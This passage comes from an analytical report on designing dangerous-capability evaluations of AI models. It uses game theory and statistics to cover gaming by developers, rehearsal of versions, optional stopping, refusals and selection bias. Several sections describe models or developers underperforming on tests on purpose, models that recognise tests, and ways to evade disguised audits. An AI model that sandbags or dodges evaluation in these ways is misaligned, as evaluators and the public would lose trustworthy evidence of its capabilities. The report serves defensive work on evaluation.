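| Good, stronger at the second task | 200 | 20% | 50% |
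| Bad | 500 | 40% | 40% |

The first task is more informative, because an examiner could reproduce the second task's success rates by randomly changing some of the first task's results. But if the examiner passes everyone who succeeds at the first task, 190 good candidates and 200 bad ones pass. Failure is the better sign of a good candidate, since 310 good candidates and 300 bad ones would fail if they all tried. But if the examiner passes those who fail, everyone will fail on purpose, and all 500 bad candidates will pass. The examiner does better with the second task, where 205 good candidates and 200 bad ones succeed.

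The gain is tiny, but the problem is common. Deb and Stewart prove that whenever a bad type is better at a task than a good type, always setting that task is a mistake for some mix of candidates and some less informative alternative. Even with group monotonicity, the best test may lead some candidates to fail deliberately if no task is the most informative or if the available tasks change over time. The available tasks do change in a sequence that starts with cheap tests and ends with in-depth ones.

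When the theorem is applied to dangerous capabilities, the candidate's motive is reversed. A model that completes the task raises an alarm, so its developer wants it to fail. By Deb and Stewart's reasoning, this is a problem because anyone can fail, so an evaluator learns from a single task only if success is rewarded. If developers had full control over their models' performance, every model would get a clear result on test B, and the probability of danger would stay at 20%.

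The evaluator should therefore choose the tools, write the instructions and run the model, so that the developer can hold back only by altering the model or withholding information. A finding that the model has a dangerous capability is still more reliable than a finding that it doesn't, because, as Kovařík and colleagues note, tests of a strategic system can establish a minimum level of capability but not a maximum.

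The theorem fits tests of safeguards better. If evaluators attack a model's filters and reward the developer when the filters hold, the developer has no reason to underperform.

### Who is doing the gaming?

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík and colleagues call for more game theory in AI testing. They argue that tests will become uninformative if evaluators ignore strategic behaviour, and that formal models can expose weak assumptions in the argument that a system is safe. They suggest starting with what economists already know about monitoring and testing.

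Companies have sold products that behaved differently during tests than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode while it ran. Some smartphones boost their performance when they run common benchmarks. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later update. A developer that weakened its model for a dangerous-capability test would be doing much the same thing.

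A model might also underperform on its own, even if its developer wants an accurate result. A rule that changes only the developer's incentives may not prevent this.

Kovařík and colleagues also warn against applying the results of a simple model where its assumptions don't hold. That warning applies to the formula η − λ, since nobody seems to have measured λ for an AI developer.

### Rehearsing, changing the model and waiting

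Developers test their own models before anyone else does, which is usually good. It becomes a problem if a developer runs the evaluator's test, or a close copy, on several versions of a model and submits the version that gets the best result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between the answers of two anonymous models, let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. Simulations and a trial on the Arena itself showed that choosing the best of several versions raises a company's rating.

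Companies on the Arena want high scores, while a developer facing a dangerous-capability test would choose the version with the lowest score. Suppose a developer privately runs test B on several versions, either all dangerous or all harmless, and submits one that the test cleared. Suppose also that the private results are independent of each other and that the official test gives the same result as the private one.

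| Versions rehearsed | Chance that a dangerous model has at least one clear version | Probability of danger after an official clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 14.0% |
| 27 | 94% | 19.1% |

With 27 versions, the evaluator learns almost nothing from a clear result. Real versions of one model would probably give similar results, so the evidence would lose its value more slowly than this.

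Economists have studied secret rehearsal in other settings. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) points to a 2014 model by Felgenhauer and Schulte, in which an agent secretly runs tests one after another and can hide unfavourable results. In several related models, the cost of testing limits how much evidence the agent can collect. That limit may be weak for AI, because a developer with a copy of an automated test can often rerun it cheaply.

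A developer can also change the model between tests, like a bank that buys liquid assets for one check and sells them before the next. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* notes that this is harder for American banks, which report their liquidity and leverage ratios together, than for European banks, which report them separately. An AI developer might weaken a model's biology skills for one test and its hacking skills for another, then release a version with both intact. A similar swap was possible on Chatbot Arena, which did not guarantee that the version in the public ranking was the one customers could use.

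How tempting it is to game the sequence depends on the consequences each test can have for the developer. Cetemen and Dilmé calculate how hard an employer can test a worker on probation before a bad worker would gain by imitating a good one. Suppose the bad worker values being hired at 10, being fired at −10 and staying on probation at 8, and loses 1 for each week he imitates a good worker.

If the test can only lead to hiring, the worker gains 2 by passing, so the employer can let good workers pass at a rate of up to once every two weeks. If it can only lead to firing, he loses 18 by failing, so the employer can catch bad workers at a rate of at most once every 18 weeks. Any stronger test would make a bad worker imitate a good one and would reveal nothing. A threat of severe restrictions could similarly encourage a developer to doctor its model, unless the evaluator can check which version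 it is testing.

Cetemen and Dilmé also find that an employer who can't commit to a plan mostly weakens the tests as probation continues, while one who can commit keeps them equally strong throughout, even when almost certain about the worker. An AI evaluator likewise has reason to fix the strength of its later tests in advance, so that it doesn't relax them after a good early record.

Waiting may be the simplest tactic. Suppose a release is 30 days away and test B takes 20. A developer that spends 11 days considering the offer hasn't refused, but the evaluator can no longer finish before the release. The developer can also use those 11 days to rehearse.

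A developer's silence is hard to interpret. In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model, a missing early report can mean that the agent had no result or that it hid a bad one. Likewise, a slow answer could come from a small company with too few staff or from a large one that expects an alarm. If developers stalled over half of dangerous models and a tenth of harmless ones, stalling would raise the probability of danger to 55.6%, the same as refusing did at those rates. The evaluator can avoid some of this ambiguity by setting a deadline and treating a late answer as a refusal.

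### What can the evaluator do about it?

Before the first test, the evaluator can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights). It should also record the filters, tools and instructions that surround the model. It can then check that every test and the eventual release use the same version.

This doesn't stop a developer from weakening the model before the evaluator records it. But the developer must then sell the weakened version, which makes holding back much more expensive. It also means that any loss of dangerous ability is real, at least until the developer trains the model further.

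Developers need to be able to repair a model after an alarm, so the tested version can't stay frozen forever. The evaluation should therefore have a retest rule that specifies which changes require a new test, how many attempts the developer gets and whether the old results still count. If test B raises an alarm and a second run comes out clear, the evaluator's conclusion should depend on what happened between the two runs.

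| What happened between the two runs | Probability of danger after the second |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the two results are independent | 20% |
| A repair that works for half of dangerous models | 5.6% |
| Training on the test questions, which halves the alarm rate for dangerous models | 57.9% |

An evaluator who forgot the first result would put all three at 2.7%. The rule should therefore keep every result on record, use new questions for the second run and require the developer to explain what it changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena. They would ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit how many versions each company could test at once, for example to three.

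**Evaluators can keep test questions secret.** *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, keeps 500 of its 1,670 questions permanently secret and ranks models on those. It also compares each model's score on the secret questions with its score on a validation set. The two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and never by more than 0.16, so a model that does much better on the validation set has probably trained on it.

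For dangerous capabilities, the suspicious result would instead be a higher score on the secret questions than on the known ones, which could mean the developer had trained its model to fail the questions it knew. Secret questions don't help if the developer has weakened the model across the whole subject. Bergemann and colleagues note that a model can underperform on dangerous tasks while keeping its general benchmark scores, so good general scores don't rule this out.

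An evaluator can also disguise its tests as requests from ordinary customers. Kovařík and colleagues analyse an AI system that can't tell tests from real use, and the same arithmetic applies to a company that profits from relaxing its filters. Suppose the evaluator sends 1,000 disguised requests and shuts the product down if it finds a single lapse. The company does best to relax its filters on about one request in every 1,000. This gives it a 37% chance of escaping detection, and if it escapes, about 10 lapses will follow in the next 10,000 requests. The evaluator will therefore probably catch the company, and lapses will be rare even if it doesn't. This method works for a product that is already on sale, but it is harder to arrange for a model that has no customers yet.

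**Evaluators could work inside the company.** An evaluator with an employee's access could see how many versions the developer rehearsed, which data it trained them on and how hard its staff tried to bring out the model's abilities. The evaluator would then learn something about λ in the formula and could correct the scores. The evaluator might also notice that a team had stopped work on a stronger version shortly before the tests began.

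Embedded evaluators can still miss things. A company might rehearse on computers they can't see, and they depend on the company for continued access. They would be most useful alongside a fixed version of the model and a full record of results, which give them something definite to check. A government tester with little leverage could ask for those two first, since they would place little burden on a developer unless it planned to swap versions or hide results.

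## What can be concluded when testing stops early?

When a developer ends an evaluation early, whatever the model has already done is still evidence of what it can do. The evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability is weaker, to a degree that depends on how many trials ran, who ended them and which tests never started.

### Why absence is harder to show

A success is firmer evidence than a failure, which may only reflect the evaluator's poor tools. Barnett and Thiergart therefore recommend protecting against more than the model has shown it can do. They add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a task might still get the missing steps from material a user gives it.

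The difference is smaller when testers are measuring how often a model does something. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a dangerous model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts with an acceptable one that does so for 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of about 14. One harmful response among the 520 would still cut the odds by a factor of 7, because a dangerous model would give about five on average. For the most severe harms, however, the question is usually whether the model can do the task at all, and one reproducible success largely answers it.

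### The limit after a run of failures

Suppose a model fails all of *n* independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails every trial, the upper 95% confidence limit is the success rate above which a model would fail them all less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below this limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing. For surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends estimating the limit as about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients and is greater than 30.

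The table shows what an evaluator can conclude if the plan was for 300 trials and the developer declines some of them.

| Trials completed, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |

If a model fails its first 60 trials and the developer declines the remaining 240, the upper limit on its success rate is 4.9%, rather than the 1% that 300 failures would give. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts would fail all of the first 60 trials about 16% of the time, but it would fail all 300 only about once in 9,300 evaluations. Even 300 failures are only limited reassurance if an attacker can try 100 times and recognise a success.

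The lost trials also affect the posterior probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose that a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, and that the probability of danger starts at 20%. After 300 trials with no successes, that probability falls to 5.2%, but after 60 it falls only to 15.6%.

The rarer the success, the more trials an evaluator needs. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research lab, calculates that it takes 299 trials to bring the limit below 1% and 299,572 to bring it below one in 100,000. She concludes that for very rare harms, evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

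A more discriminating test can save many trials. A clear result on test B divides the odds of danger by nine. By Kaur's arithmetic, the same reduction takes about 4,400 harmless responses if dangerous models respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones to one in 2,000. If a developer will allow only a few more trials, the evaluator should therefore use them for the deep test.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop exact statistical tests for claims that a model's success rate is below a safety threshold. The paper is on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but it is unclear whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop. They applied the tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their claims that a capability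 was absent, because they had run too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Evaluators also correct for testing several capabilities, since each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Under the simplest correction, an evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of any error across ten claims allows each claim a 0.5% chance. Showing that a success rate is below 1% then takes 528 failures in a row for each capability instead of 299.

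### What the limit assumes

**The trials must be independent.** Benchmark questions often come in families of similar wording, so a model that fails one will probably fail the others. If 300 trials consist of 12 families of 25 questions, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they count as only about 88 independent trials, by a standard approximation that Kaur uses. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 3.3%. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one independent trial, because someone else would have to repeat the whole attempt to replicate it.

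**The evaluator must make a full effort to draw the capability out.** Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%, a 14-fold increase. If an attacker could improve on the evaluator's tools by as much, a 1% limit on the success rate would become 14%. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If the procedure often fails to reveal the capability in that model, a failure on the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. The check could mislead if the new model recognises tests and underperforms on purpose.

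*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators can justify this assumption more easily for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To assess misuse, they only need to do better than likely attackers, which is easier if they can retrain the model or remove its safeguards and attackers can't. For a model acting on its own, they would have to find nearly everything it can do, and it is unclear how they could show this.

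**The tasks must represent the real danger.** Failure at a substitute task is reassuring only if causing the harm requires the ability to do that task. For example, a model might fail a test of writing new attack software and still help an attacker who uses existing software. The limit from 300 such failures would be correct for the tested task but wouldn't apply to the attack. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML) studies when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of them. It finds that when the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ.

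### When someone watching the results decides when to stop

If testing stops when the model has failed every trial so far, the upper limit on its success rate is higher than it would be after more failures, but it is still valid. The limit would be wrong only if a model with a high success rate had failed an unusually long run of trials, which is equally unlikely whatever the developer planned to do next.

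Stopping early causes problems when the claim allows for some successes and the developer can stop when the results look best. Suppose the developer wants to show that the model succeeds less than 10% of the time. An ordinary test with a fixed number of trials supports this claim after no successes in 29 trials, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. If the true rate is exactly 10%, each of these tests has just under a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim. The chance is much higher if the developer watches the results and stops as soon as they pass any such test.

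| Result that would support the claim | Chance of error if the number of trials is fixed | Chance of error by this point if the developer can stop at any favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 29 trials | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| At most 1 in 46 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| At most 2 in 61 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| At most 3 in 76 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| At most 4 in 89 | 5.0% | 11.5% |

Statisticians call it optional stopping when a tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop. A developer who keeps checking the results is certain, with enough patience, to reach a point where they look favourable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about continuous peeking in general. The developer needn't intend to deceive anyone. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) observes that evaluators routinely stop runs early because of interim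 results, budget limits or the withdrawal of a model.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, reports that Bayesian methods are immune to optional stopping only under certain conditions.

### Methods that allow stopping at any time

If an evaluator keeps an e-process, the kind of running score already described for drug trials, it can let the developer stop testing at any time. Statisticians often explain an e-process as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

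Here the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 10% of the time. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 10%, these multipliers average 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The evaluator concludes that the rate is below 10% only if the score reaches 20.

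As in the drug trials, if the hypothesis is true, the score has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the developer stops testing. Statisticians call this guarantee Ville's inequality. It requires more trials. The evaluator needs 36 failures in a row instead of 29, or 56 trials instead of 46 if one of them is a success.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from different times can be multiplied without losing the guarantee, which makes the method suit staged evaluation. The evaluator can look at the first stage before deciding how many more trials to propose, then continue from the existing score. If trials within a batch are related, the evaluator has to bet on each batch as a whole. If the model changes, the score from the earlier version doesn't apply to the new one.

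Sequential tests can also save time. The running score is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's full test has a second boundary, at which the evaluator stops because the evidence favours the opposite conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that such a test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed one when the capability is absent. An evaluator could therefore offer to stop early if the results are good enough, which may make a long test easier for the developer to accept.

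These methods control the error in interpreting the trials, but they can't make up for a weak search. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a simulated AI system that did worse on some chemistry questions. Auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed the faulty system because they seldom found the weakness. An auditor that knew where to look could prove the fault with 15 to 25 questions.

They also show that a system can't pass an audit early if the audit is based on an open-ended search. Suppose the auditor claims that it can find a fault, if there is one, within 300 trials. Until all 300 have run, no method that is valid at every stopping time can reject that claim more often than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a fault in the remaining trials. If the developer stops the search after 60 trials, the result is inconclusive, however well the system has done.

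### Tests that never ran

A running score for hacking can't replace a biology test that the developer refused. An evaluator who doesn't want to guess why tests never ran can calculate worst-case bounds by assuming first that every missing result would have been good, then that every one would have been bad. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski described this method for surveys in 1998.

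At the refusal rates used earlier, developers decline test B for half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 820 take the test, and 162 of those (19.8%) trigger an alarm. The alarm rate across all 1,000 would be 16.2% if the 180 untested models would all have passed, and 34.2% if they would all have failed. A compulsory test would have given 26%, which is within these bounds but well above the 19.8% among accepted tests.

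The gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing results, here 18 percentage points. If 40% of the remaining developers also refuse, for unrelated reasons, the bounds widen to 9.7% and 60.5%. An evaluator who trusts an estimate of who refuses and why can narrow the bounds by treating each refusal as evidence, but the conclusion then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

If a regulator requires a single model to get clear results on ten tests and the developer declines three of them, the model could fail any or all of those three. Extra trials on the other seven therefore cannot show that it meets the requirement.

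### Who volunteers for a test?

An experiment on COVID-19 antibody testing shows how misleading results from volunteers can be, and how an evaluator might detect the problem. *Selection bias in voluntary random testing*, by Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, covers 882 randomly chosen Chicago addresses that received a home blood-sampling kit between December 2020 and March 2021. The researchers randomly offered each household $0, $100 or $500 for returning a sample.

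Only 14.2% of households took part, including 11.5% of those offered $0 or $100 and 29.1% of those offered $500. The sample was too small to correct the antibody results, so the researchers instead studied a local COVID-19 risk index that runs from 1 to 10. They knew the index for every address, including those where no one took part, so they could check each estimate against the true value.

| Group or method | Average risk index |
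|---|---|
| All invited households | 5.3 |
| Households that took part | 4.3 |
| Took part when offered $0 or $100 | 3.9 |
| Took part when offered $500 | 5.2 |
| Worst-case bounds | 1.5 to 9.2 |
| A standard statistical correction (the Heckman model) | 7.2 |

Participants came from safer neighbourhoods than the invited households as a whole. Comparing participants across the randomly assigned payment groups would have revealed this even without data on the households that did not take part. The groups started out alike, so their participants should have had the same average neighbourhood risk if taking part were unrelated to risk.

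The worst-case bounds contained the true figure but were too wide to be useful. The lower bound assumes that the 85.8% who didn't take part all had an index of 1, which gives 0.142 × 4.3 + 0.858 × 1, or about 1.5. The narrower methods all missed the true figure. Adjusting for the racial make-up of neighbourhoods still left the estimate half a point too low, and the Heckman model's estimate was nearly two points too high.

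Dutz and colleagues suggest that these corrections failed because people had two reasons for not taking part. Some declined the invitation, while others never noticed it. The high payment drew in households from riskier areas than those of the usual participants, which suggests that people who decline face higher risks. Households that responded only after a reminder postcard came from safer areas, so a single model of reluctance can't describe both those who decline and those who don't notice.

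An AI evaluator could vary its terms at random in a similar way, for example by paying the developer's costs for some tests. If better terms halved the refusal rates for both dangerous and harmless models, the alarm rate among accepted tests would rise from 19.8% to 23.2%. That rise would show that developers had been refusing tests selectively. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the evaluator would have to vary the terms across many tests and models, and a difference of that size could easily be missed because of random variation. Developers might also object to getting worse terms than their competitors.

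The distinction between declining and never responding is easier to apply. An evaluator who counts both as "not tested" will struggle to correct for either.

### What the record must contain

To interpret an unfinished evaluation, readers need to know what the evaluator planned and offered as well as what it found.

| What to record | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Every planned trial, with the stopping rule, written down before the first one runs | See how much is missing and choose the right statistical method |
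| Every offer, with its date, terms and model version, including offers that got no answer | Calculate worst-case bounds |
| Every refusal, with the reason given and who made the decision | Judge whether it is evidence of danger |
| Every stop, with who ended the trials and which results they had seen | Check for optional stopping |
| Every trial that ran, including those in abandoned series | Calculate the upper limit correctly |
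| The tools used, and how often they succeed on a model known to have the capability | Judge whether a failure means much |

Kaur's reporting template covers much of the last two rows and also includes the number of responses to each prompt, which can change what a count means. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave 4 harmful cases out of 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each. The figures show how many prompts could lead to a harmful response, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

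Barnett and Thiergart would also have developers publish and justify the assumptions behind any safety claim, with outside experts reviewing them. Development would have to stop if the justification was inadequate. Even without that penalty, a published list of assumptions would let readers see which conclusions depend on tests that were never run.

Without such a record, "60 trials, no successes" is ambiguous. If the evaluator planned 60 trials, the upper limit on the success rate is 4.9%. If it planned 300 and the developer stopped the run after 60, the limit is the same, but the decision to stop may itself be evidence. If the developer ran five series of 60 and reported only one, which had no successes, the limit rises to 7.4%, and readers can't know this unless the record includes the other four.

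## Do staged, refusable tests reveal more than a fixed battery?

Staged, refusable tests can reveal more than a compulsory battery, but only if developers refuse tests for most dangerous models and very few harmless ones. Allowing refusal lets the evaluator see what developers choose, which a compulsory battery does not, but the evaluator loses the results of any test they refuse. The value of seeing that choice depends on who refuses and why, so neither design is better in general.

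### Five yardsticks

The first yardstick is the evaluator's remaining uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous. It is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the evaluator is certain either way. Its average over all models equals the average squared error used earlier to compare tests. This yardstick measures information alone, regardless of how anyone uses it.

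Regulators care more about the resulting mistakes, which are missing dangerous models and restricting harmless ones. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a regulator sets the pass mark for new drugs to minimise a combination of false approvals and false rejections, knowing that companies decide whether to apply. Statistics can't determine how to weigh the two errors. The calculations below again assume that the regulator restricts any model that is at least 50% likely to be dangerous, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad.

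The last two yardsticks are cost and participation. Test A still costs 1 and test B costs 10. Participation is the share of developers that take every test they are offered. It is the easiest yardstick to count, but it can mislead. For example, every developer may accept test A, even though its result alone never changes the regulator's decision.

### The running example under each design

The refusal rates in this table are assumptions, and no one has measured them for AI developers. In the staged rows, every developer takes test A, and its result doesn't affect how often developers refuse test B. The evaluator knows the rates and takes refusals into account.

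| Design | Refusal rate for dangerous and harmless models | Remaining uncertainty | Dangerous models missed, of 200 | Harmless models held back, of 800 | Testing cost | Developers who take every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 0.160 | 200 | 0 | 0 | |
| Test A alone | None | 0.140 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Staged | 70% and 46% | 0.112 | 84 | 82 | 5,920 | 49% |
| All-or-nothing battery | 50% and 10% | 0.088 | 46 | 94 | 9,020 | 82% |
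| Staged | 50% and 10% | 0.080 | 86 | 30 | 9,200 | 82% |
| Compulsory battery | None | 0.067 | 20 | 80 | 11,000 | 100% |
| Staged | 90% and 5% | 0.044 | 20 | 40 | 8,800 | 78% |

The rates of 70% and 46% come from the earlier example in which 40% of all developers refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. At those rates, the staged design does much worse than the compulsory battery on every measure except cost and the number of harmless models held back, which is nearly the same for both. At rates of 90% and 5%, the staged design misses no more dangerous models than the compulsory battery, holds back half as many harmless ones and costs less.

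The two designs with rates of 50% and 10% show that the measures can rank designs differently. The staged design leaves less uncertainty than the all-or-nothing battery and leads to fewer mistakes in total, 116 instead of 140, but it misses 86 dangerous models instead of 46. Under the all-or-nothing battery, every refuser has a 55.6% probability of danger, so the regulator restricts all 180 of them. Under the staged design, the regulator also has their results on test A. Refusers that came out clear on A have only a 38.5% probability of danger, so the regulator doesn't restrict them.

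A regulator that worries most about missed dangers could restrict every refuser under the staged design too, and would then get exactly the same figures as with the all-or-nothing battery. So if the refusal rates are equal, a staged evaluation is never less useful than an all-or-nothing one, apart from the small extra effort of running test A on the refusers. But the refusal rates may well differ, because a developer that has to decide before seeing any results may decide differently.

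### What a refusal adds and what it takes away

If the evaluator could ask each developer whether it accepts test B, get an honest answer, and then run the test anyway, the evaluator would know both the developer's choice and the test result. Comparing this hypothetical design with the real ones separates the two effects of a right to refuse.

| Refusal rate for dangerous and harmless models | Uncertainty under the compulsory battery | Reduction from knowing the developer's choice | Increase from losing the refused results | Uncertainty under the staged design |
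|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 46% | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| 50% and 10% | 0.067 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.080 |
| 90% and 5% | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.044 |

(The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

Developers' choices to accept or refuse a test are more useful than the results lost to refusals if nearly all the refusals concern dangerous models. If many developers refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, their choices reveal almost nothing and the evaluator loses valuable test results. In practice, the evaluator can't get both honest choices and a full set of results by testing the models anyway, because a developer that knows its answer will be ignored has no reason to answer honestly.

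Small changes in how often developers refuse tests of harmless models strongly affect whether the staged design reveals more than the compulsory battery. If developers refuse for 5% of harmless models, the staged design leaves less uncertainty once they refuse for about 56% of dangerous ones. If they refuse for 10% of harmless models, that threshold rises to about 85%. If they refuse for more than a sixth of harmless models, the compulsory battery leaves less uncertainty even when every developer with a dangerous model refuses.

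These calculations apply to developers that know something about their models. An uninformed developer decides using only results the evaluator also has, so its refusal adds no information. An evaluator with the full results of a compulsory battery could delete those the developer would have refused to provide and be left with what the staged design would have shown. The compulsory battery is therefore always at least as informative as the staged design when the developer is uninformed. If such a developer declines test B after an alarm on A, the remaining uncertainty is 0.110 instead of 0.067.

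At the other extreme, if tests are free, developers are informed and unravelling is complete, then every developer accepts every test, so the right to refuse makes no difference to what the evaluator learns.

### Would developers keep refusing at these rates?

The refusal rates in the best row of the comparison, 90% for dangerous models and 5% for safe ones, can't last if developers care only about how dangerous their models appear. At those rates, acceptance is such strong evidence of safety that even a model that sets off an alarm on test B still looks fairly safe, so developers of dangerous models would gain by accepting.

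The developer of a dangerous model does much better by accepting test B than by refusing it, whatever the result of test A. After an alarm on A, refusing B raises the evaluator's estimate that the model is dangerous to 93%. Accepting B brings the estimate to 42% if B also raises an alarm and about 1% if it doesn't, or 37% on average. After a clear result on A, the estimate is 69% if the developer refuses B and averages 10% if it accepts. In both cases, accepting also keeps the estimate below the regulator's 50% limit.

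Developers with dangerous models would therefore start to accept, and the refusals that made the row look so good would disappear. They would keep refusing only if a confirmed alarm harmed them in some other way, perhaps because it could be used in court or would oblige the company to warn its customers. In this example, that extra harm from an alarm on B would have to be as bad for the developer as 62 to 66 percentage points of suspicion.

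The rates of 50% and 10% are easier to sustain. After an alarm on test A, a developer with a dangerous model can expect 71% suspicion if it accepts test B and 79% if it refuses. Accepting is no longer better if an alarm on B carries extra harm worth about 8 points of suspicion. If A raises no alarm, 4 points are enough.

At 70% and 46%, developers with dangerous models instead have a reason to refuse. After an alarm on A, the estimate is 53% if they refuse and 71% on average if they accept. More of them would therefore refuse, hidden among developers who refuse for unrelated reasons, until refusal looked suspicious enough to deter them.

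An evaluator therefore chooses the rules but can't pick refusal rates from a table, because the rates under those rules depend on what developers know and what they stand to lose.

### What can a series of limited tests achieve?

An evaluator in a refusable design can run only the tests the developer will accept. Ni, Shen and Tang (2023), in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, study how far a series of limited tests can substitute for an ideal one. A "sender" runs tests in public and can choose each one after seeing the earlier results. A "receiver" updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts when the tests are over. Both start with the same beliefs, and neither has private information.

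A series of tests can do better than any single available test. In one of their examples, restated here in terms of danger, a model has a one in three chance of being dangerous, and the evaluator succeeds only by becoming certain whether it is. The evaluator can use two kinds of test.

- **A bold test** gives certainty two thirds of the time. Otherwise it leaves the probability of danger at 50%, and no further test is available from there.
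- **A cautious test** gives certainty only half the time. Otherwise it moves the probability of danger to two thirds (or back to one third, if it was already at two thirds), and both kinds of test remain available.

An evaluator with only one test to run should choose the bold one, which will succeed 67% of the time. With two, it should run the cautious test first and then the bold one if necessary, because starting with the bold test can leave it with no way to continue. This order succeeds 83% of the time. Three tests raise the success rate to 92%, and ten raise it to 99.9%.

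No series of tests can do better than the single test the sender would choose if every test were available. Any series amounts to one larger test with the same range of final beliefs, and an unrestricted sender could have run that test at once. Ni and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, a series does equally well if the sender can follow every intermediate belief with a test that leads either to a desired final belief or to another belief from which it can continue.

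Their model lets the available tests depend on the current belief, which suits an uninformed developer that accepts test B at some levels of suspicion and refuses it at others. In the earlier example, a developer that values a clear result on B at between 23 and 35 accepts B only after a clear result on A. The remaining uncertainty is 0.140 with A alone, 0.110 with the series and 0.067 with a compulsory battery. The series leaves less uncertainty than A, the only test the developer would accept at first, but after an alarm on A the developer refuses B and testing stops.

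Ni and colleagues also find that if the number of tests is unlimited and an optimal series exists, the sender can always choose the next test from the current belief alone. With a fixed number of tests, the sender also has to consider how many are left, as in the example, where it saves the bold test for last. An AI evaluator with a deadline has to do the same.

The simpler rule probably fails for informed developers. An evaluator might put the probability of danger at 40% because two tests disagreed, or because the developer refused one. In the second case, what the developer privately knows will also affect its response to the next offer, so the evaluator needs to remember the refusal.

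The sender in this theory wants to influence the receiver, not necessarily to inform it. If the evaluator is the sender and wants accurate estimates, the freedom to run tests in series helps everyone who relies on those estimates. But a developer that effectively chooses the next test by refusing the others can use the same freedom to steer the regulator towards a favourable decision. The theory therefore doesn't support letting developers direct the sequence of tests.

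### Has anyone compared the designs for AI?

No published simulation or experiment seems to compare staged, refusable tests of AI models with a fixed battery. The simulation of the AI evaluation ecosystem by Dave and colleagues comes closest in scope. It runs for 40 monthly rounds and includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator.

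Dave and colleagues use it to study whether an evaluator should keep its benchmarks private. For each benchmark, they measure the gap between a company's score and how well its model serves the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matches. When the evaluator switched from entirely public to entirely private benchmarks, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three. It widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models.

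The private versions weighted skills differently, which sometimes gave companies credit for skills they already had. The private test of clinical reasoning, for example, gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, where the companies were strong. Scores rose, but the models didn't serve customers any better.

This simulation can't show whether staged, refusable tests reveal more than a fixed battery, because its evaluator scores every company in every round and no company can refuse. But it shows why a comparison should let companies respond over time. When Dave and colleagues applied the private weighting to the companies' starting abilities, they got the direction of the change wrong on three benchmarks. The correct pattern appeared only after the companies adjusted their research to the benchmarks.

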